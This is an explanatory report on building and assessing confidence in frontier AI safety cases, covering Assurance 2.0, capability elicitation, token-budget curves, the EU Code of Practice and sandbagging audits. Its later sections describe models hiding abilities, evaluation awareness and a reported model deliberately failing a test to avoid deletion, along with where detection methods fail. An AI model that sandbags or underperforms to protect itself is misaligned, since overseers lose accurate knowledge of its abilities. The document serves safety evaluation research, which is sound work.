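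The evaluators may also be unsure how likely the test is to miss a capable model. Suppose they think a capable model has a 10% chance of hiding its ability completely, and that the test otherwise misses 5% of the time. Of the 200 capable models, 20 would then hide their ability and the test would miss another 9, so a model that appears incapable would have a 29 in 829 chance, or 3.5%, of being capable. Adding more puzzles of the same kind could reduce the 9 other misses, but it wouldn't catch the 20 models that hide their ability.

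### Assurance 2.0

These calculations help only if someone has noticed the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases, partly to expose such doubts. Its standard is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that people have examined all credible objections so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. Some uncertainty may remain, but whoever builds the case has to identify it.

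Every inference needs a written justification and must be deductive, meaning that if the narrower claims and the side-claims are true, the broader claim has to be true. If those claims only suggest the broader one, Bloomfield and Rushby argue, the inference is either fallacious or missing a claim. Someone still has to judge whether a side-claim is true, such as the claim that a list of hazards is complete, but a reviewer can now see the judgment and challenge it.

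Evidence supports the argument in two steps. The first step establishes a claim about something measured, such as "the model solved 6 of the 40 puzzles". The second step, which requires most of the judgment, uses that result to support a more useful claim, such as "the model cannot match an apprentice in real attacks".

The assessor decides how much the evidence adds by comparing how likely that evidence would be if the useful claim were true and if it were false. In the illustration above, a reassuring result is 20 times as likely from a model without the capability as from a model with it when the test misses the capability 5% of the time, but only twice as likely when it misses half the time. The assessor needs this comparison because someone who was confident before a test can remain confident after it even if the test showed very little.

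A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), asks safety case writers to record in the case each defeater and how they dealt with it. They can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument to address it, or accept it as a residual doubt. Until they do one of these, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported.

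Accepting a residual doubt requires assessing its risk. A doubt that poses a significant risk has to be dealt with, but minor doubts can remain if there are few enough of them. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a person has to review the items that an automatic program checker can't settle. Ten such items might be acceptable, but 100 would not be.

Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming would not meet this standard. DeepMind listed several defeaters but said its case would still hold in the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

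Counting resolved defeaters is a limited way to measure confidence in an argument. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a scheme in which an argument with eight of its ten defeaters resolved scores 8|10. The score doesn't show how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence, and one of the two unresolved defeaters could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

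### An AI argument with seven parts

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues, focusing on the template's claim that the model poses no risk of entirely new kinds of attack. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for supporting this claim with evidence but no argument connecting the two.

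Barrett and colleagues sketched a possible argument, part of which is that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and withdraw the model within one more. Each of these three claims has its own evidence and a second claim about that evidence, such as that a shutdown drill was realistic. The seventh claim is that there would be no delay between the stages.

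They gave these seven elements made-up probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying each claim's probability by that of its side-claim gives 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for withdrawal. With 80% for the absence of delay, the overall confidence is

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80 ≈ 0.17.

This calculation treats the elements as independent. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts, which works whether or not the elements are independent. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so this method can't guarantee any confidence.

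The developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements to reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim by either method. A full safety case has many more elements, so the developer would need even more confidence in each one. If the six claims in the running example were independent and the developer had 95% confidence in each, its overall confidence would be only about 74%.

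Both methods also penalise thoroughness. Replacing one vague claim with five precise ones probably improves the argument, but the calculated confidence may fall because there are more claims to doubt. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the absolute figures deserve little trust and that comparing them is more useful.

They compare two defeaters: new kinds of attack have sometimes gone undetected for weeks, and managers under pressure to keep the model online might not follow the shutdown procedure. Refuting the defeater about detection would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the one about managers would raise it only to 20%.

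Barrett and colleagues also proposed a score for deciding which defeater to investigate first. It adds this gain in confidence to the probability that the defeater is correct, then divides by the effort needed to investigate it. In their example, the gains are much smaller than the probabilities and barely affect the score, so a team using the score would have to choose the weights carefully.

A developer could instead make a weaker claim, such as that the chance of losses above some number of billions is below a stated percentage. It is easier to be confident of this than that there is no unacceptable risk. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting the probability into the claim where possible, because the argument's author then has to justify that figure with methods that suit the system. But if monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, someone still has to estimate how much harm it would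 do, even though nobody has yet described it.

### Panels of language models

Someone also has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used language models in a Delphi procedure, in which experts give estimates separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. They used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close enough.

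The team first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were about events after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the experiment. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than Metaculus's human forecasters, even though the humans often had more recent information. It also gave less extreme probabilities, which can improve calibration but make forecasts less useful. This is why Cooke's scoring also rewards narrow ranges.

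The panel then judged eight defeaters from the cyber template. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including that attackers have better training data than the evaluators and that evaluators under pressure choose tasks that suit the developer. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model schemes to defeat the extra training meant to reveal its abilities.

Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, but this shows only that the procedure is consistent, since fifty copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. Seven of the estimates are so close together that they hardly help a team decide which defeater to tackle first. The 19% is a language model's estimate of whether language models deceive their testers, which is weak evidence on that question.

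Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested such panels more thoroughly. They gave five copies of a model different expert roles and, in the full procedure, had another copy summarise the discussion. Nobody can check an estimate of an unobservable risk, so they first tested the panels on similar questions with known answers. Each panel saw most AI agents' scores on a set of hacking tasks and, in a single round without discussion, estimated the score of an agent that had been left out.

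Panels using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by an average of 4 to 6 percentage points across three sets of tasks, while guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of this accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and tasks, and most of it came back when they revealed the agents' names, so the panels were relying heavily on what they knew about particular AI models. On one set of tasks, the largest errors came when the missing agent was better than any the panel had seen, and a developer judging its most capable model yet is in much the same position.

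The panels' stated ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Discussion also made the panels look more certain than they should have. In a study of ransomware risk, it cut the average difference between roles played by the same model from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points, but the difference between the two models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. Disagreement between models is therefore a better sign of uncertainty than disagreement within one panel.

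Lorenz and Fritz also compared the panels with human experts, who may also be wrong. Two human panels estimated how much an AI model would help someone develop malware, and their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 differed from one of these panels by only 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. For sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, both models' middle estimates were about half the human experts' middle estimate.

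Researchers can rerun these panels and inspect their reasons, which is an advantage. In the ransomware study, both panels gave surprisingly low figures for the size of a ransom. Their written reasons showed that most of the panellists had started from the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human ones. Language models can therefore help expose a badly posed question, but the study can't show how accurate they are on risks that nobody can observe.

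### Graydon and Holloway's objection

Better probabilities wouldn't help if the method for combining them were unsound. In a 2017 paper, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They changed some of the numbers in the inventors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system was safe enough.

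One example concerned a system that is safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence in the list to 0.01%, the result fell only to 86.4%, even though a decisive claim was now almost certainly false.

Averaging causes similar problems. If 19 claims are strong and one is very weak, the average is still high. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If an author splits the stronger claim into ten parts and gives each part 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

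Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 checks the logic first and calculates confidence only for arguments that pass, so a claim with 0.01% confidence would never reach the calculation. They call the splitting example contrived, since a tenth of a test programme justifies less confidence than the whole. That is true, but the assessors have to remember to lower the figures, and the studies by Cooke and colleagues suggest that most experts are overconfident.

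Bloomfield and Rushby also accept part of the criticism. They no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts as a general method, and instead choose the calculation according to how the claims work together. Their example has three claims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their errors may be related in any way | Subtract all the doubts from 100% | 55% |
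| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal share of the dangers | Take the average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion in an independent way | Multiply the doubts, then subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

Choosing a row is also a judgment, and here it matters more than any of the three original figures. For the seven-day argument, Bloomfield and Rushby found that multiplication was correct because every stage has to succeed and each depends on the ones before it. The running example also needs all six of its claims, so averaging would hide a weak one. A developer can use the last row only if they have different kinds of evidence for the same claim, with different weaknesses.

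Graydon and Holloway also complained that inventors usually illustrate their methods with examples rather than test them in experiments or on historical cases. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method hasn't been tested in these ways either. Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

The external reviewers of DeepMind's argument considered giving numbers but decided against it because they found the necessary probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too closely related. A more precise calculation also wouldn't settle the main dispute, which was whether the tests measured the right ability. They concluded that the evidence moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth to cause harm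 in real use.

### Finding the decisive claims

Numbers can show which judgments matter most, even when nobody trusts the overall probability. Bloomfield and Rushby show this with an argument that a program is correct because it passed its tests. They admit that their probabilities were "plucked from the air". In their model, an incorrect program still had a 33% chance of passing. One cause was the test oracle, which decides whether each output is right. The original argument had assumed that the oracle was correct. When they required evidence that the program's specification was clear enough to test against, the chance fell to 13%.

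In the running example, raising the test's chance of a miss from 5% to 50% makes the remaining risk about nine times as large, while halving the evaluators' initial estimate, from 20% to 10%, only about halves it. The developer should therefore put more work into capability elicitation and checks for sandbagging than into refining that estimate.

This conclusion doesn't depend much on the invented numbers. If the initial estimate is anywhere between 5% and 50%, the weaker test leaves between seven and ten times as much risk as the stronger one. The risk remaining after the stronger test varies much more, from 0.3% to 4.8%. So a developer who can't defend any particular figure for the risk may still have good grounds for saying which judgment needs the most scrutiny.

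Developers can share this information without publishing a probability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask the developer which parts of its argument it considers weakest. Ideally, the reviewers would first identify the weakest parts themselves, so that the developer's answer doesn't influence where they look.

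## Judging that a model's abilities were fully drawn out

A reassuring test result means much less if capability elicitation was weak. Developers usually argue that it was good enough by saying that they tried many prompts, gave the model tools and ran each task several times. A reader can't tell from this whether the effort was enough without also knowing whose efforts the testers had to match.

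### What the claim has to specify

Capability elicitation is adequate if no relevant actor, within a stated budget and period, could get materially more out of the model than the testers did. "Materially" needs a number too, which is the margin: how much extra performance would leave the conclusion standing. For the running example, a developer might write:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Actor | A non-expert with ordinary paid access, who can copy published scaffolds but can't retrain the model |
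| Budget | €10,000 of usage |
| Period | Six months from release |
| Margin | Up to 7 more puzzles out of 40 |

A scaffold is software that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and tells it when to plan, act or check its work. The margin is 7 because the model solved 6 puzzles and the threshold is 14.

Which actor the testers should match depends on the threat. If the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), skilled people could retrain the model, so the testers would have to retrain it too. If the danger is sabotage by the model itself, there may be no human attacker, and the testers then have to match the company's own staff and the tools they give the model.

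An actor can be described quite precisely. For example, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines one kind of attacker, in its provisions on model theft, as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

A developer who says only "we tried hard" has not specified any of the four terms, and a dispute about Claude Opus 4 shows why they matter. Anthropic argued that the model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had reported no results from very expensive scaffolds, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 samples. METR thought that with such scaffolds the model might reliably do hour-long software tasks. It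 still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of the budget (those scaffolds would be too costly and impractical) and partly because of the margin (a model that could do hour-long tasks would still be far from able to carry out serious sabotage).

### The UK AI Security Institute's protocol

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the institute's researchers use across their work. They establish a baseline score, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They keep the tasks for tuning separate from those for the final measurement, since a prompt tuned to particular tasks will look better than it is. Then they work through prompting techniques, tools and scaffolds, and fix any glaring failures.

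Researchers also report, in a standard format, which methods didn't raise the model's score. This helps anyone who later has to judge whether the model's abilities were fully drawn out, because a list of ten methods that didn't help is much better evidence than a statement that the score stopped rising.

The protocol also covers different kinds of attacker, who vary in how well they can apply these techniques, how much they know about the subject and how much computing power they can afford. The same model can therefore have several relevant scores, one for each kind of attacker.

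The institute calls this work "part science, part craft", and treats its more creative parts as evolving norms. As with software standards in aviation, a record can show that the team followed the checklist, but researchers need other evidence that an untried method would have added little.

### Curves of performance against effort

One way to get such evidence is to keep increasing the effort and see whether the score keeps rising. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It measured effort in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Each model could use millions of tokens per run, summarise its earlier work when it ran short of space, and submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right.

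| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
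| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because testers already use large token budgets for those benchmarks. When the UK AI Security Institute started from 1 million tokens instead, increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. A capability elicitation gap, the difference between the performance testers got from a model and what someone else could get, therefore means little unless testers state the starting budget.

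For a safety argument, the most useful part of the curve is its right-hand end. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising there:

slope = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2.

Growth is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call it weak if it is below 1. On 71 hacking puzzles of the kind in the running example, growth was still above 1 at 50 million tokens for all ten models they examined.

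Suppose the model in the running example solved 5 of its 40 puzzles with 5 million tokens each and 6 with 10 million. One puzzle is 2.5 points, so the slope is 2.5/0.301, or about 8 points per tenfold increase. If each further doubling added another puzzle, the model would reach 14 after eight doublings, at 2.56 billion tokens per puzzle. At an invented price of €2 per million tokens, one attempt at a puzzle would cost about €5,100, which the actor in the table could afford. With a budget of €1,000 per attempt, the same actor could buy only 500 million tokens, and the model would solve 11 or 12 puzzles on this trend. Whether capability elicitation was adequate therefore depends on the actor's budget, which many test reports don't mention.

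If the score doesn't rise in the last doubling, the result is more reassuring, but a small test can't show that the curve is flat. If none of 200 runs (five on each of 40 puzzles) first succeeds in the last doubling, the true gain could still be as much as 1.5 points, by the 95% rule used earlier for software. This treats the runs as independent, which is generous. Even at that rate, a gain of 20 points would take about 10,000 times as many tokens, so a rough measurement is enough here.

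The attacker may not need special skills to use a larger token budget. In tests on a simulated corporate network and an industrial control system, the UK AI Security Institute found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, and it saw no plateau. This required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

AI agents also need far more tokens for longer tasks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a human expert an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A test that stops at 10 million tokens therefore provides very little evidence about whether an agent can carry out attacks that would take an expert a week.

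A flat curve also tests only one way of using the token budget. On HealthBench, more tokens within a run added almost nothing. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted the best answer, the average success rate rose from 50% to 78%. An attacker would get the full benefit only if they could recognise the best answer, which a non-expert might be unable to do. Recognising it is easier in hacking, because an attack visibly works or fails.

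### Other teams and other scaffolds

A second team may think of methods that the first did not. The UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular each tested models on their own private hacking tasks. Both found that newer models kept gaining from larger budgets while older ones gained less. Their agreement makes the pattern more credible, but it can't show how much either team missed, because they used different tasks.

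If two teams work on the same puzzles without sharing notes, the overlap in their results gives a rough estimate of how many puzzles both missed that the model can solve. Suppose the first team gets the model to solve 6 puzzles and the second gets it to solve 8, including 4 of the first team's 6, or two-thirds. If the second team found the same share of all the puzzles the model can solve, the total is 8 ÷ 2/3 = 12. The teams found 10 between them, so both missed about 2.

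Ecologists use this method to count animals. Here it will usually underestimate, because both teams tend to find the easy puzzles and try the same popular techniques. A low estimate is therefore only mildly reassuring, though one near the threshold is a clear warning.

The choice of scaffold alone can greatly change a model's score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while the difference for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

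Some of the 28 points may come from the tools, since the simplest scaffold had different ones. A better scaffold doesn't have to cost more. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a scaffold that writes a plan before acting, was the most accurate combination on the harder questions and also the cheapest. An actor with a small budget for tokens can still copy a better scaffold.

### Fine-tuning on the task

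A developer can also train the model further on worked solutions to some puzzles and then test it on others. If the training was competent and the score barely rises, that is good evidence that better prompts would not have raised it much either. If the score jumps, the testers can't easily tell whether the training uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one. The distinction doesn't matter for an actor who can retrain the model, since that actor can get the higher score either way, but the higher score may overstate the danger from an actor limited to prompts.

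To find out how often a technique misses something, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. In *The Elicitation Game*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, researchers trained models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and then tried to bring it out by other means. *The Elicitation Game* can therefore compare techniques against a known answer, though an ability that researchers hid on purpose may differ from one that nobody has noticed. (A model that hides an ability for its own reasons is a separate problem.)

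### Failed runs with trivial causes

A model may fail a task because it refused the request, a tool crashed, or it ran out of tokens, and such failures are not evidence about its ability. In Starace's experiment, a software defect caused errors in many runs, mostly with the two more elaborate scaffolds. The gap between scaffolds for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions was 14 points when Starace counted those runs as wrong answers and 28 points when they were excluded.

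Models also often run out of tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their answers were right, 39% of unsuccessful runs on TerminalBench ended because they used up their token budget. On HealthBench, nearly all unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, which is stronger evidence that it could not do better with that method.

In the running example, testers can read the transcripts of all 34 puzzles the model failed and count each failure with a trivial cause as a possible success. If there are no more than 7 such failures, the model stays below the threshold. If there are 8 or more, the testers must fix the causes and rerun those puzzles before they can claim that it is below the threshold.

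Reading thousands of transcripts takes a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) presents early results from analysing them systematically.

### Gains after release

The most direct evidence that a model's abilities were not fully drawn out, or elicited, is that someone later gets better results from the same model. According to work that Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33% of the problems in a software benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with more thorough elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute mentions research in which elicitation techniques improved models about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

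In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model builds a scaffold for a weaker one without seeing the final test questions. This raised the weaker model's score by an average of 27.5 points across four benchmarks, and to a perfect score on one. The gains were largest where the builder could turn the reasoning into fixed steps. On harder benchmarks, a scaffold designed by people still did better. The benchmarks tested reasoning, not dangerous tasks, so the figure may not carry over to hacking or biology. But the method is a problem for any claim about the future, because testers can't use scaffolds built by models that don't exist yet.

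Developers also change models after release or between test rounds. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before. Because this was a different version, the result doesn't show that the earlier testers had missed anything. But a safety argument that identified the model only by name would still have gone out of date.

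### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. The duties took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code uses the term "model elicitation" for technical work that brings out the full range of what a model can likely do. Developers who sign the Code must use methods that are at least state of the art, and must minimise both the risk of underestimating a model and the risk that it deceives its testers. They have to match two things in particular:

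- the capability elicitation that misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario could manage
- the conditions in which they expect people to use the model, including its scaffolds and tools

Under the European Commission's requirements, testing teams also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find and fix bugs or refusals that lower the scores. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods.

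When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for underestimated abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and improvements after the assessment. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

Developers also have to keep a justification current. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* requires an update if, for example, the model gains new tools, its users can use more computing power on each task, or test methods improve materially. A developer's most capable models need an update at least every six months, unless their abilities haven't changed or a more capable model will replace them within a month.

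The Code therefore covers all four terms of the claim, but it leaves most of the values to the developer, who chooses the risk scenario and with it the misuse actor and that actor's budget. The margin only has to be "appropriate". Oddly, the Code specifies the skills and budget of someone who might steal a model, but not of someone who might misuse it.

Public reports are less complete than this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed with the Code's requirements. Its entries include flexible token limits in hacking tests and success rates over five attempts in some weapons tests. These details show what the testers did, but a reader also needs to know which actor they were trying to match.

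### What is left to judge

Even if the curve has nearly flattened, a second team found little more, fine-tuning barely helped and no failures had trivial causes, someone still has to judge what would happen with more effort than anyone tried. The slope of the curve is a reasonable guide for the next doubling or two, but a poor one for eight doublings, because a model may suddenly start to solve a harder class of puzzle, or may get stuck.

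The evaluators also have to guess at methods that nobody has invented yet, which no test can cover. Experts may know which ideas other researchers are working on, and this gives them some help in guessing a few months ahead. Over several years, the judgment is more like the forecasts of AI progress that experts got wrong in the 2022 tournament.

Evaluators can replace most of this guesswork with a margin and an expiry date. The question is then whether anyone will find a way to solve 8 more puzzles in the next six months, which is much narrower than whether the team found everything. Three conditions would make it reasonable to leave that question to an expert:

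- The developer fixes the margin before the test, so nobody can shrink it to fit a disappointing result.
- The margin is at least as large as the gains that others have found in comparable models over a similar period.
- The claim lapses on the expiry date, or earlier if a much better method appears, unless the developer tests the model again.

Some developers already have something close to an expiry date for the claim that a model's abilities were fully drawn out. Anthropic, for example, said in February 2026 that it expected to publish a new risk report every three to six months. But a new report renews the claim only if the testers repeat the capability elicitation with current methods.

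### Are the margins themselves guesses?

One objection is that this only moves the judgment to the choice of margin. Someone chose 7 puzzles and six months, and could have chosen 3 puzzles and two years. A margin can also make a weak test look rigorous.

Records of past gains are the best answer to this, and they can show that a margin is too small. In the running example, a gain of 20 points would bring the model to the threshold. Larger token budgets produced average gains of about 12 points or less. But better scaffolds for Opus 4.7, scaffolds built by a stronger model, and more thorough work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet each produced gains of between 27 and 30 points. If the developer tried only one simple scaffold, a 20-point margin is too small.

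These records aren't enough to determine how large the margin should be, because most of them start from a weak baseline. A developer that has tried several good scaffolds has already achieved part of the possible gain. It needs a record of how much people later improved on its own best scores. It could build one by retesting each older model on the expiry date, with the newest methods and the same puzzles.

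Suppose it has done this for *n* models, and the next gain is as likely as each earlier one to be the largest. The next gain then has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding all the earlier ones. A margin equal to the largest past gain would therefore be too small 20% of the time with 4 past gains, and 5% of the time with 19.

Few developers have 19 comparable models, and the assumption behind the formula is doubtful. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so later gains may be bigger than earlier ones. A developer should therefore make the margin at least as large as the largest past gain.

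A margin that evaluators expect to hold until a stated date is still a guess, but it is better than their assurance that "we tried hard", because it can be checked. Regular retests would give evaluators the feedback they now lack, and after some years a developer would know which of its evaluators tend to set margins that hold.

All of this assumes that the developer can act when a claim expires. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it. Once a company has published the weights, it can't recall the copies, so the claim has to hold for as long as anyone uses them. The margin would then have to cover many years of new methods, and nobody has records of gains over such a long period for models like today's.

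## Judging that a model did not hide its abilities

Margins and retests allow for methods that the testers didn't think of. They don't help if the model sandbags (deliberately underperforms), because it may do so at every retest. The developer in the running example therefore also has to argue that its model did not sandbag, which is probably where expert judgment is weakest.

### What the claim says

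The claim is that the model did not sandbag, meaning that it did not strategically do worse on the tests than it could have done with the same prompts, tools and token budget. Holding these conditions fixed distinguishes sandbagging from weak capability elicitation. Suppose the model fails one of the 40 hacking puzzles. If it would have succeeded with a better scaffold, capability elicitation was weak. If it found the solution but submitted a wrong answer to avoid the restrictions a high score would bring, it sandbagged.

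Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. An aware model can still try its hardest, but awareness makes sandbagging easier, because a model that underperforms only in tests has to recognise them. Evaluation awareness also makes tests of behaviour less reliable, since a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

Openly refusing a task lowers a model's score, but it isn't sandbagging, because the testers can see the refusal and won't mistake it for a lack of ability. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused some of the work.

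### Why reviewers get so little feedback

Unlike an engineer load-testing a beam, someone testing a model for sandbagging has to consider whether the model is cooperating, because most of the evidence consists of the model's own answers, its written reasoning and its explanations when asked. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate picture of how the model reasons.

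Anthropic defended the narrower claim that Claude Opus 4.6 can't carry out long step-by-step reasoning without writing the steps down. When testers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, which suggests that the original wording held no hidden content. The claim does not rule out short, simple reasoning that never appears in the text. METR had objected in 2025 that the tests Anthropic was using could miss "instinctual" misaligned reasoning.

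Confirmed cases are also rare. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in any of their four models. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had found by December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a case closer to spontaneous sandbagging, in which a model worked out all the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. A case like this shows that sandbagging is possible, but not how common it is.

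Reviewers have few real examples of models hiding abilities to learn from, and a reviewer who wrongly clears a model will probably never find out. The best substitute is an exercise in which one team prepares models that hide an ability and another team tries to find them without being told which ones they are.

### The auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute ran such exercises with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. In the main game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed by 10 percentage points or more on at least one test. The other three were harmless, but two had odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to say how likely each model was to be sandbagging, and on which tests.

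To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and no more than 50% to each harmless model. A referee also had to find its evidence reasonably clear. The team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. In the second phase it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

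The team lost both phases. In the first, it classified only one of the five models correctly. It gave all three harmless models a probability of sandbagging above 90%, but gave Cedar, which was sandbagging, just 25%. The team wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it identified Cedar as sandbagging and cleared one harmless model, but it became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, so it was right about only two of the five.

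| Method | The two sandbagging models | The three harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and trying prompts | Led the team to suspect one and miss the other | Led the team to suspect all three |
| Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | Gave correct warnings about one on many tests | Gave some false alarms |
| Training on one correct solution to a test question | Restored full performance in both | Sometimes raised scores too |
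| Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse | Did not reliably restore performance | Did not help to tell them apart |

The third row includes analysis done after the game, because the blue team ran out of time to train every model on every test. Taylor and colleagues think that with that training, the team would probably have caught the second sandbagging model and cleared another harmless one. Some false alarms would still have been hard to avoid.

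In the first phase, two of the five models were sandbagging. The team suspected four models, but only one of those was sandbagging, which is worse than picking four at random would do on average. An expert's opinion that a model does or doesn't look suspicious may therefore provide no information, and the team's mistakes were visible only because someone knew which models were sandbagging.

### Removing sandbagging and detecting it

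Training on a correct solution was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because training can also sharply raise the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging. The blue team had to tell these two kinds of model apart, but a developer making an inability argument often doesn't need to. In the running example, the developer could train the model on one solved puzzle, test it on the others, and use the higher of its scores from before and after training.

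The difference still matters to a developer, because a model that hid one ability may have misled its testers in other tests, so the developer needs to recheck every other result.

The auditing games also can't establish how often the training method works. Taylor and colleagues had ten models in all, including five in a practice game, and a single blue team, so they give no detection rates. Suppose the method restores performance in a fraction *p* of sandbagging models. It worked on both models in the main game, which would happen with probability *p*². The lowest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one where

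*p*² = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.22.

The method might therefore miss as many as 78% of sandbagging models. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, testers would need 59 successes in a row.

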